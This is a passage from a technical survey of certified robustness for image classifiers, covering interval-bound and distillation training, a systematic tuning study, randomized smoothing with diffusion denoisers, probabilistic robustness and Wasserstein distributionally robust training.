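Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to CROWN's slope. The method is ordinary adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss expressive if increasing one parameter raises it continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss, and proves that MTL-IBP has this property. The related CC-IBP mixes the gaps before computing the loss. When the loss function is convex, as cross-entropy is, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. SABR is also expressive, because its box can grow from just the attack point at radius zero to the whole set at radius ε.

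The best weight on the bounds, α, depends strongly on the radius ε. In the tuned MTL-IBP networks of Kaulen and colleagues, α was only 0.001 or 0.002 at ε = 2/255 but between about 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255. In the distillation experiments in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise as the weight on the bounds falls. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but it collapses below a certain weight.

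A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not prove that a network is robust, because it may be lower than the worst-case loss. After training, a verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, must establish on how many images the network is provably robust.

### Training on whole output sets

Koller and colleagues replace the intervals with zonotopes and train on the size of the output set as well as its position. Their loss is

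(1 − τ) · loss at the centre of the set + (τ/ε) · size of the set.

In this formula τ is a weight, not a box radius. The size is computed from the zonotope's generators, the vectors that describe how far it extends in each direction. Set-based training backpropagates a set of gradients, one for each point of the zonotope, whereas other methods backpropagate a single gradient from one worst-case output taken from the bounds. The size term pulls every point towards the centre. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to dynamical systems.

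The training aims to produce a network that a verifier can check in one pass, without branching. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, set-based training gave a clean accuracy of 63.87%, compared with 54.20% for SABR and 46.54% for IBP. A single zonotope pass certified 37.79% of the images for the set-trained network, compared with 39.96% for SABR and 36.83% for IBP. The network trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 82.96%, but the same pass certified none of the images.

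These figures are much lower than other studies report for IBP and SABR, at least partly because the verifier did not branch. They are more useful for comparing the methods with each other. Set-based training lost its advantage on TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. It led to proofs for only 0.02% of the images, against 3.68% for SABR. It is also slower, because each layer must process a matrix of generators, which can have as many columns as the network has inputs and neurons combined.

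### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A network can also be provable by design. If no score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel, the gap between two scores can fall by at most 2ε over a max-norm ball of radius ε. A single run of the network on the unchanged image is then enough to certify its prediction whenever the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

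A layer cannot increase the largest change in its inputs if each neuron computes a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. SortNet, the strongest network of this type in the max norm, also sorts its values by size, which cannot increase the largest change either. This limit holds throughout training, so the method needs no interval bounds.

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%. The best ReLU network compared in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* has a certified accuracy of 35.84%. At ε = 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below the best ReLU network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius. SortNet's result there at least shows that the images do not limit certified accuracy to 36%.

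Another approach simplifies a ReLU network without changing the training loss. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some ReLUs with linear functions and trains only against attacks. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, this gave better clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy than IBP training, in much less time, though MTL-IBP produced a more robust network than grafting did.

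### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Attack-trained networks are more accurate than provable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to provable networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is an attack-trained network with the same architecture as the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that keeps the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's, both at the attack point and across the interval bounds. Over six repetitions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one percentage point and did not significantly change certified accuracy.

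AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applies the teacher only to the attack part of the loss:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x, student at x′) + α · bound loss.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's class probabilities at the attacked image x′ are from the teacher's at the unchanged image x. With an ordinary label, a larger gap between the scores always lowers the loss, whereas a teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the best gap for the student is log 9, about 2.2. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

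Training on attacked images is essential for the student to match its teacher's robustness. A student that learned to match its teacher only on clean images, without any bound loss, had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When the student instead learned to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gave the clean image, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.62%, slightly higher than the teacher's.

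AD-CERT reaches a certified accuracy of 65.08% at ε = 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 79.21%. The published figures for CC-Dist are 64.60% and 81.55%, so neither method is better on both measures. In the AD-CERT paper's own comparison, which used the same teacher and settings for both methods, CC-Dist's certified accuracy was 59.80%, which is 4.8 points below its published figure and more than five points below AD-CERT's. However, the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and according to the paper, more tuning might close part of the gap.

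### The same tuning for every method

Kaulen and colleagues set out to remove this source of error. Earlier teams mostly tuned their methods by hand and published one network for each benchmark. For their 2025 benchmark, CTBench, Mao and colleagues tuned methods more systematically but still chose a single network per method, often one that favoured certified accuracy. Comparing one network per method does not show which method is better when one network has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher certified accuracy.

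The study instead looks for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other setting found raises one measure without lowering the other. It compares IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network. The search covers all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius, the strength of the attack, and each method's own weights.

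An optimisation algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts both accuracies for untried settings, and picks the setting likely to improve the front most. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, 100 with each of three random seeds. They also set minimum accuracies to avoid spending trials on networks that were accurate but unprovable, or provable but inaccurate.

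Complete verification of every trial would have taken far too long, so the search used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to estimate certified accuracy. The team then ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where a front held several nearly identical networks, they verified only one. The estimates ranked the networks almost perfectly at 8/255 but less well at 2/255, where the rank correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some good settings there.

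The table compares selected networks from these fronts with earlier published results. The earlier figures are from CTBench, except those for SABR, which are from its original paper.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean, earlier | Certified, earlier | Clean, tuned | Certified, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
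| | SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
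| | SABR | 28.85% | 20.46% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

### Old methods and small radii

Some of the apparent progress since IBP came from poor tuning of the older methods, most clearly CROWN-IBP. At ε = 2/255, CTBench reported CROWN-IBP 11.2 points behind MTL-IBP in clean accuracy and 7.3 points behind in certified accuracy. After joint tuning, it trails by about 3.5 points on both. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP needs a gradual shift from clean loss to bound loss, which later researchers had dropped. Plain IBP also did better with more weight on the clean loss, but at this radius it is still more than ten points behind MTL-IBP in clean accuracy, so the newer losses are a real improvement at small radii.

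The newer methods had also been under-tuned. On TinyImageNet, tuning raised SABR's clean accuracy by 11.8 points and its certified accuracy by 8.4 points. Tuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of the images, while AD-CERT, which uses a teacher, certifies 28.19% at almost the same clean accuracy. The study did not include either distillation method, so it is unclear how much a teacher would add to a well-tuned loss.

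Several of the best settings were unusual. The SABR network with 81.96% clean accuracy was trained at about 1.5 times the test radius, and its attack searched an even larger region. The search over settings only tried α up to 0.5, and one of the selected MTL-IBP networks at 8/255 used that maximum, so a wider range might have given better results.

A whole front also shows how much clean accuracy is lost for a given gain in provability. At ε = 2/255, SABR's most accurate network has a clean accuracy of 83.10% and a certified accuracy of 60.03%. The SABR network in the table has 1.1 points lower clean accuracy and 4.1 points higher certified accuracy. SABR's most provable network loses another 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy at this radius, 64.61%, but this is only about a tenth of a point above SABR's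 best.

### The stall at the larger radius

At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the combined front. MTL-IBP's most provable network certifies 35.74% of the test images, and plain IBP's certifies 35.35%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of half a point or less as insignificant, because retraining with new random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a point. By this standard, the newer methods have not raised the highest certified accuracy at this radius, though they reach a similar level with somewhat higher clean accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP are the better choice for users who want high clean accuracy and will accept lower certified accuracy. AD-CERT's 35.84% is also within half a point of plain IBP's result.

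The training method limits the robust accuracy of De Palma's CC-Dist networks, so a faster verifier would not help much. The networks average 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.05% certified accuracy. Their true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so better verification could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

The loss of clean accuracy also rises steeply with the radius. At 2/255, one of De Palma's student networks was 6.7 points less accurate on clean images than its attack-trained teacher, and at 8/255 the difference was 23 points (55.13% against 78.16%). Under AutoAttack, the same students were only 2.6 and 4.8 points behind. Since teacher and student share an architecture, most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from training for proofs, not from network size. The teacher's results also show that a conflict between accuracy and robustness does not explain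 the whole difference, though some conflict may be unavoidable for these images.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their accuracy on the test images. This favours settings that happen to suit those images, so the published accuracy overstates how well the network would do on new ones. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic", but followed it in their main experiments to make their results comparable with earlier ones. The tuned figures in the table are therefore inflated too.

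To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only at the end. At 2/255, every new front was worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set. At 8/255, the same was true almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance on new images. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, which usually makes a network perform worse.

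The search trained each setting only once per trial, so a setting could also reach the front because of a lucky random seed. When the team retrained the selected settings with three seeds and averaged the results, some were worse than others on both measures.

A fair comparison also takes a lot of computing time. Verifying the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, and the SABR front took 1,585. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts nearly unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore urge researchers to aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than use longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

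The study covers only images up to 64 × 64 pixels and only changes bounded in the max norm. Its main results are for a single seven-layer design, though side experiments include a few wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions. Kaulen and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold for other datasets, newer training methods or more complex uncertainty sets.

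## Statistical certificates from random samples

The certified training experiments above used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and their proofs had to follow bounds through every layer. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a certificate from how often it predicts each class, so it works with networks of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which no other kind of certified defence had done at the time. However, each certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

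### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. Smoothing turns it into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f gives most often. Suppose this class wins with a probability p above one half. Then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

measured in the Euclidean norm. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The certificate applies only to g, and f may still be fragile.

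The formula comes from considering the worst case when an attacker moves the input by a distance d. The noisy copies then scatter around the new point, but we only know how f behaves on copies around the old one. The proof therefore uses the worst f that returns the class with probability p at x. This f makes its errors where the move raises the density of noisy copies most. For Gaussian noise, that depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move, so the worst f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move, at distance σ Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the distance is σ Φ⁻¹(p) − d, and the class keeps its majority as long as this is positive. The direction of the move makes no difference because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the certified region is a Euclidean ball.

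The formula gives the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because for some base classifier with the same p, the true radius of g is no larger. For linear classifiers the formula is exact. For example, the boundary of the earlier classifier with the score 2a − b is 0.67 away from the input (1, 0.5). With σ = 0.5, about 91% of noisy copies keep their label, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.67. A neural network has a curved boundary, so the true radius of g may be larger than the certified one.

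### Sampling, errors and abstention

For a neural network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then draw n fresh copies and count how many the network assigns to that class. Reusing the first copies would make the class's share look too high. The count gives a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001. This bound replaces p in the formula.

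If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because a class with a smaller p would win all n votes with probability below α. The table shows results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the winner | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 2.41 |

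The number of copies therefore limits the radius, even for a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. Each hundredfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Extra copies also help little when the vote is not nearly unanimous. If the true share is 99%, even an unlimited number of copies would give a radius of only 1.16.

When the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, and the image counts as uncertified. Ordinary predictions also come from a sample, and the predictor abstains when the two leading classes are too close. In an ImageNet test with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius. Such a change may bring the vote close to a tie and cause frequent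 abstentions, although it should almost never cause a wrong answer.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

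*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic certificates, objects that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. When the vote is unanimous, however, reducing the allowed rate, α, from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. The first objection still holds wherever a user needs certainty, because α can never reach zero.

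### Noise training and diffusion models

A classifier trained on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. This gave a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Later work raised this to 57% with methods that attack the smoothed classifier during training, increase its certified radius directly, or combine several networks.

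Another approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. An early version in 2020 certified only 33% of images at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. They picked the model's step whose noise level matches σ, rescaled the noisy image to fit that step, and estimated the clean image in one pass. Using a public diffusion model and a public classifier without further training, they certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5.

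Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that this lowered the classifier's accuracy. They suggest that each step adds a little new noise and so destroys information about the original image. *DensePure* (2022) nevertheless uses ten steps, repeats them 40 times with different random draws, and takes a majority vote. This compensates for the extra randomness but needs 400 denoising passes for every noisy copy. *DiffSmooth* (2023) calls this repetition impractical. It denoises once, makes several copies of the result with a little noise added to each, and averages the classifier's outputs, which takes much less computation.

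A single denoising pass leaves errors in the image that the classifier has not learned to handle. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tune the classifier on the most harmful errors. A gradient attack adjusts the noise so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, which then trains on that image.

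The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five Euclidean radii. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so a row does not describe a single classifier.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
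| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is probably the strongest ImageNet result from 2025 or 2026, but it comes from only 100 test images. With that sample size, a figure of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it can't be ranked against *DensePure*'s 67.0%. The gain over the simpler method is better supported, because in the same study a version of Carlini and colleagues' method trained on ordinary denoised images scored one to seven points lower at every radius.

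Part of the progress since 2019 comes from better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used a large transformer trained on a much bigger image collection than the standard ImageNet set. When *DensePure* tested their method with a convolutional network trained only on standard ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 76% to 67%.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, still list *DensePure* as the best ImageNet method at radii 1.0 and 2.0. Their own method reaches 45.7% at radius 1.0 without sampling noisy copies, but it relies on an estimate of how fast the network's output can change. If that estimate is too low, the certificate can be wrong, and no stated error probability covers this.

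### Choosing the noise level

Since R is proportional to σ, a large radius needs strong noise, and strong noise hides the details that distinguish classes. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this tradeoff on ImageNet with the diffusion method. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 74.4% at radius 0, 52.4% at radius 1.0 and zero at radius 2.0. At σ = 1.0, accuracy at the same radii was 56.0%, 37.4% and 24.0%. Accuracy fell to zero at σ = 0.5 because the number of samples was capped at 10,000, and even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 1.6 at that noise level.

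The best σ differs from image to image, so Sun and colleagues use a second network to choose it. The formula assumes that σ is constant throughout the certified ball, but an attacker might be able to change the second network's choice within that ball. They therefore smooth that network too and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates are added.

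After fine-tuning, their ImageNet system scored 74.0% at radius 0, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A single system can thus cover the whole range, which neither fixed noise level did well. But at every listed radius, the better of the two fixed levels scored higher, so the trade-off between accuracy and radius remains.

### The maximum norm in high dimension

A Euclidean certificate also covers a smaller max-norm ball. If each of the D numbers in an input changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε√D, so a certificate of radius R covers changes of up to R/√D in each number. For CIFAR-10, √D is about 55, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 in each number.

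At this small radius, smoothing competes well with the deterministic methods. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at Euclidean radius 0.5, with an accuracy of 91.2% at radius 0. The best ReLU network at ε = 2/255 had about the same certified accuracy but a clean accuracy of only 79%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards smoothing, because its classifier was trained on far more images. At ε = 8/255, the required Euclidean radius is 1.74. *DiffSmooth* certifies 27.0% at radius 1.75, compared with about 35% for interval-trained networks and 40% for SortNet.

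An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so √D is about 388 and ε = 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, certifying this radius would require a σ of at least 3.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures tolerate more noise because a network can average neighbouring pixels, but accuracy already dropped by 18 points between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

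Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise distribution that guarantees max-norm robustness for every base classifier must have a typical size per pixel that grows in proportion to ε√D. Kumar and colleagues proved a related limit for noise drawn independently for each pixel. Both results concern certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box, so they do not apply to deterministic bounds, which use the network's weights.

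### Inputs that really are random

In smoothing, the designer adds the noise and the attacker chooses the change to the input. In other applications, the input is random, for example because of sensor error, and nobody is trying to cause a failure. We can then ask how often the network fails.

One set of votes is enough to answer both questions. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the correct label at σ = 0.5. With an error probability of 0.001, this shows that f gives the right answer on at least 99.31% of such copies and that no change shorter than 1.23 can alter the answer of g. Only the second result covers the worst input, and it applies only to a system that answers by majority vote. Such a system can also vote over random rotations or other changes to an image instead of added noise.

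In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2021) certify the first kind of statement. They give each output a safety level, which is negative when the output is unsafe. For a classifier, this can be the correct class's score minus another class's score. The network's probabilistic robustness level is the highest value that the safety level reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − q, where q is the failure rate the user will tolerate. If this value is at least zero, the output is safe with probability at least 1 − q.

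Their method draws random inputs, runs the network on them, and finds a region of outputs that contains nearly all the probability. Among the regions it can describe, it chooses the one with the best guaranteed safety level, because a region fitted only to be small can include unsafe outputs even when the network is safe often enough. The method works for any network and needs only samples from the noise distribution, not a formula for it.

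The result involves two probabilities: the failure rate q, and the chance that an unlucky sample made the certificate wrong. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/q, so very rare failures are hard to rule out. For example, if the chance of a wrong certificate is set at 0.001, a simple counting argument requires about seven billion samples without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a billion.

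Anderson and Sojoudi argue that worst-case certificates are too pessimistic for random noise, but warn that their own statistical certificates "may completely fail" against an adversary. They also depend on the noise distribution, so they may no longer hold if a sensor ages and its errors grow.

### Training against most changes

Probabilistic robustness can also be a training goal. Robey and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and it forms a chapter of the thesis by Robey. The network should answer correctly for all but a small share ρ of the changes in the uncertainty set, where the designer chooses a distribution over that set, for example a uniform one. The objective replaces the maximum in adversarial training with a quantile:

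min over w of E[ (1 − ρ)-quantile over random δ of loss(x + δ, y; w) ].

The quantile is the smallest value that the loss does not exceed for at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the changes. It is in effect the worst-case loss when ρ = 0 and the median loss when ρ = 0.5.

A quantile is awkward to minimise because it depends on a single loss, which is the 90th smallest when there are 100 sampled changes and ρ = 0.1. The training algorithm therefore minimises the average of the ten largest losses, known as the conditional value at risk. This average is never below the quantile, so making it small keeps the quantile small.

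The weaker goal can remove most of the conflict with clean accuracy. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the worst change of size 0.1 cut the best clean classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 73.8% by shifting every feature against the label. If each feature instead changes independently and uniformly by up to 0.1, the shifts mostly cancel. The same classifier then gives the right answer under at least 99% of the changes for about 90% of inputs. This is about 2 points below its clean accuracy, compared with a drop of 18 points when it must resist all changes.

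The CIFAR-10 experiments of Robey and colleagues are consistent with this. Their networks had almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones, well above that of PGD-trained networks, and they resisted random changes better than either. But they misclassified nearly every image under a PGD attack.

An attacker does not choose changes at random, so the rarity of harmful changes offers little protection. The two-coordinate classifier passes a test with ρ = 0.02 at ε = 0.6 because only one change in 64 is harmful. PGD still finds such a change in three steps.

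## Guarantees over nearby data distributions

Smoothing and probabilistic robustness both concern changes to a single input. But when a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, all its images change at once, some more than others. Distributionally robust training addresses such shifts by preparing a network for every data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

### A budget for moving data

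Distance here means the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. A plan for the move states how much probability goes from each original point z₀ to each new point z, where a point includes both an input and its label. Moving a unit of probability from z₀ to z costs c(z, z₀). The robust training problem is then

min over w of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E[loss(z; w)] for z drawn from P,

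where P₀ is the data distribution, W the distance and ρ the budget. Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance between inputs as the cost, and make any change of label infinitely expensive. A budget of 0.09 then allows every input to move by 0.3.

An adversary limited only in how far it moves inputs on average can usually cause more errors by moving some inputs farther than others. Suppose a classifier is right on ten equally likely inputs, which lie 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 from its decision boundary. If each input may move by at most 0.3, the adversary can push three of them to the boundary, and accuracy falls to 70%. If instead the average squared move may be at most 0.09, the squared moves can total 0.9. Moving the nearest five inputs to the boundary uses 0.55 of this. The sixth needs 0.36, so the remaining 0.35 is enough to move 97% of its probability. Accuracy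 falls to about 40%, although the farthest four inputs have not moved. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) credits Ho-Nguyen and Wright with the general result, which expresses the worst-case error in terms of the inputs' distances to misclassification.

### The dual bound

A direct search over all nearby distributions is impractical, but one can replace the budget with a price γ per unit of cost. Take any P within the budget and the cheapest plan that produces it. Averaging over this plan gives

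E[loss(z)] = E[loss(z) − γc(z, z₀)] + γE[c(z, z₀)].

The last term is at most γρ, because the plan stays within the budget. The term before it cannot exceed the value obtained by choosing the best z for each z₀ separately. Therefore

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + E[ sup over z of (loss(z) − γc(z, z₀)) ],

where the expectation is now over the original data. The bound holds for every γ ≥ 0. When the loss and the cost are continuous, its lowest value over γ equals the worst-case loss exactly. The search over distributions has become a separate search around each data point, plus a choice of one number.

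In one dimension the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let the loss be z itself and the cost (z − z₀)². The expression z − γ(z − z₀)² is largest at z = z₀ + 1/(2γ), where it equals z₀ + 1/(4γ). The bound is therefore

mean + γρ + 1/(4γ),

which is lowest at γ = 1/(2√ρ), where it equals the mean plus √ρ. For ρ = 0.04 the best price is 2.5, and the bound exceeds the mean by 0.2. The adversary reaches this value by moving every point up by 0.2, at an average cost of exactly 0.04. A price of 5 also gives a valid bound, but a looser one, 0.25 above the mean.

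### Training with a price

For a neural network, the search around each point could be as hard as finding the worst change in a norm ball. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using a large penalty γ. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and c has an upward curvature of at least 1. Once γ exceeds L, the downward curvature of −γc outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the loss minus γc is concave and has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. A large γ corresponds to a small shift in the data distribution, so the argument works only for small shifts. It also needs a smooth network. The kinks of a ReLU rule out any finite L, so the experiments mainly use ELUs, which replace the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve.

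For each training example, the algorithm takes 15 gradient ascent steps on loss − γc, starting from the example, and then uses the resulting point to update the weights. Unlike PGD, it has no fixed radius or projection. An example moves far if the loss rises steeply around it and hardly at all if the loss is flat. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training. Under the smoothness conditions, the algorithm provably approaches weights where the gradient of the robust objective is close to zero, though these may not be the best weights.

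The certificate extends the dual bound from the training sample to the unknown distribution that produced it. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all weights, prices and budgets at once,

worst-case loss near the true distribution ≤ γρ + training average of the sup + error term.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss. The error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, but it grows with t and with the variety of functions the network can represent. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the moves made during the search on the training data. Sinha and colleagues concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses. Applying the dual bound to a test set avoids the error term, but the result then covers only distributions near that test set.

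On handwritten digits, their network and four others, including one trained with PGD, all had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. Theirs was the most robust to small PGD attacks. For 98% of the training images, the function loss − γc was concave near the image. When they halved the penalty γ to allow larger shifts, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the method lost most of its advantage. Networks trained on max-norm attacks did better than theirs under large attacks.

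The plotted certificates lay above the measured worst-case loss on test data, as they should, but the plots leave out the error term. Also, where concavity fails, gradient ascent may stop below the global maximum, so the average of the values it finds may be too small to be an upper bound. The plots therefore support the theory but do not certify the digit network.

A second experiment tested the training method on a change in physics. A learning agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary shifted the state that followed each action. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

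| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments, both agents lasted all 400 steps. The agents stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and no certificate covers the altered environments. Still, the result suggests that training against small shifts in the state can help with much larger changes in the system.

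### Estimates from gradients

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, approximate the worst-case loss without solving the dual problem. Write the budget for squared cost as ρ = δ². For small δ,

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + δ · (root mean square of the gradient's size).

In the one-dimensional example, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the formula gives the mean plus √ρ, which is exact. For a network, the approximation error vanishes faster than δ but has no bound at any given δ.

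The same analysis gives an attack that moves each image in proportion to the size of its gradient. It reduces to ordinary PGD if every image has the same limit. Bai and colleagues ran it on leading networks from RobustBench. In the max norm at δ = 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which limits every image separately, and 45.46% under the distributional attack. In the Euclidean norm at δ = 0.5, the corresponding averages were 75.78% and 61.69%.

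The attack needed a new loss to achieve this. With one of AutoAttack's own losses, the max-norm figure was 79.00%, even though a distributional attacker has more freedom than a pointwise one. The older loss rewarded the attack for changing images the network already misclassified. The new loss is zero for those images, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

Bai and colleagues also estimate accuracy from the average loss. If correctly classified images have an average loss of 0.2 and misclassified ones 2.2, an overall average of 0.4 means 90% are classified correctly. If an attack raises the overall average to 0.6 and the two group averages stay the same, accuracy must have fallen to 80%. Upper and lower estimates of this kind took at most 1.5 seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes.

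The lower estimate is a valid bound only in the limit of small δ. It assumes that the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant and that the distributions of correctly and wrongly classified images each move by much less than δ. Taken literally, the second condition is very hard to meet, because moving every image by δ in the same direction moves both distributions by δ. At 8/255, some of the lower estimates were higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so those estimates cannot be lower bounds.

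### An exact solution for shallow networks

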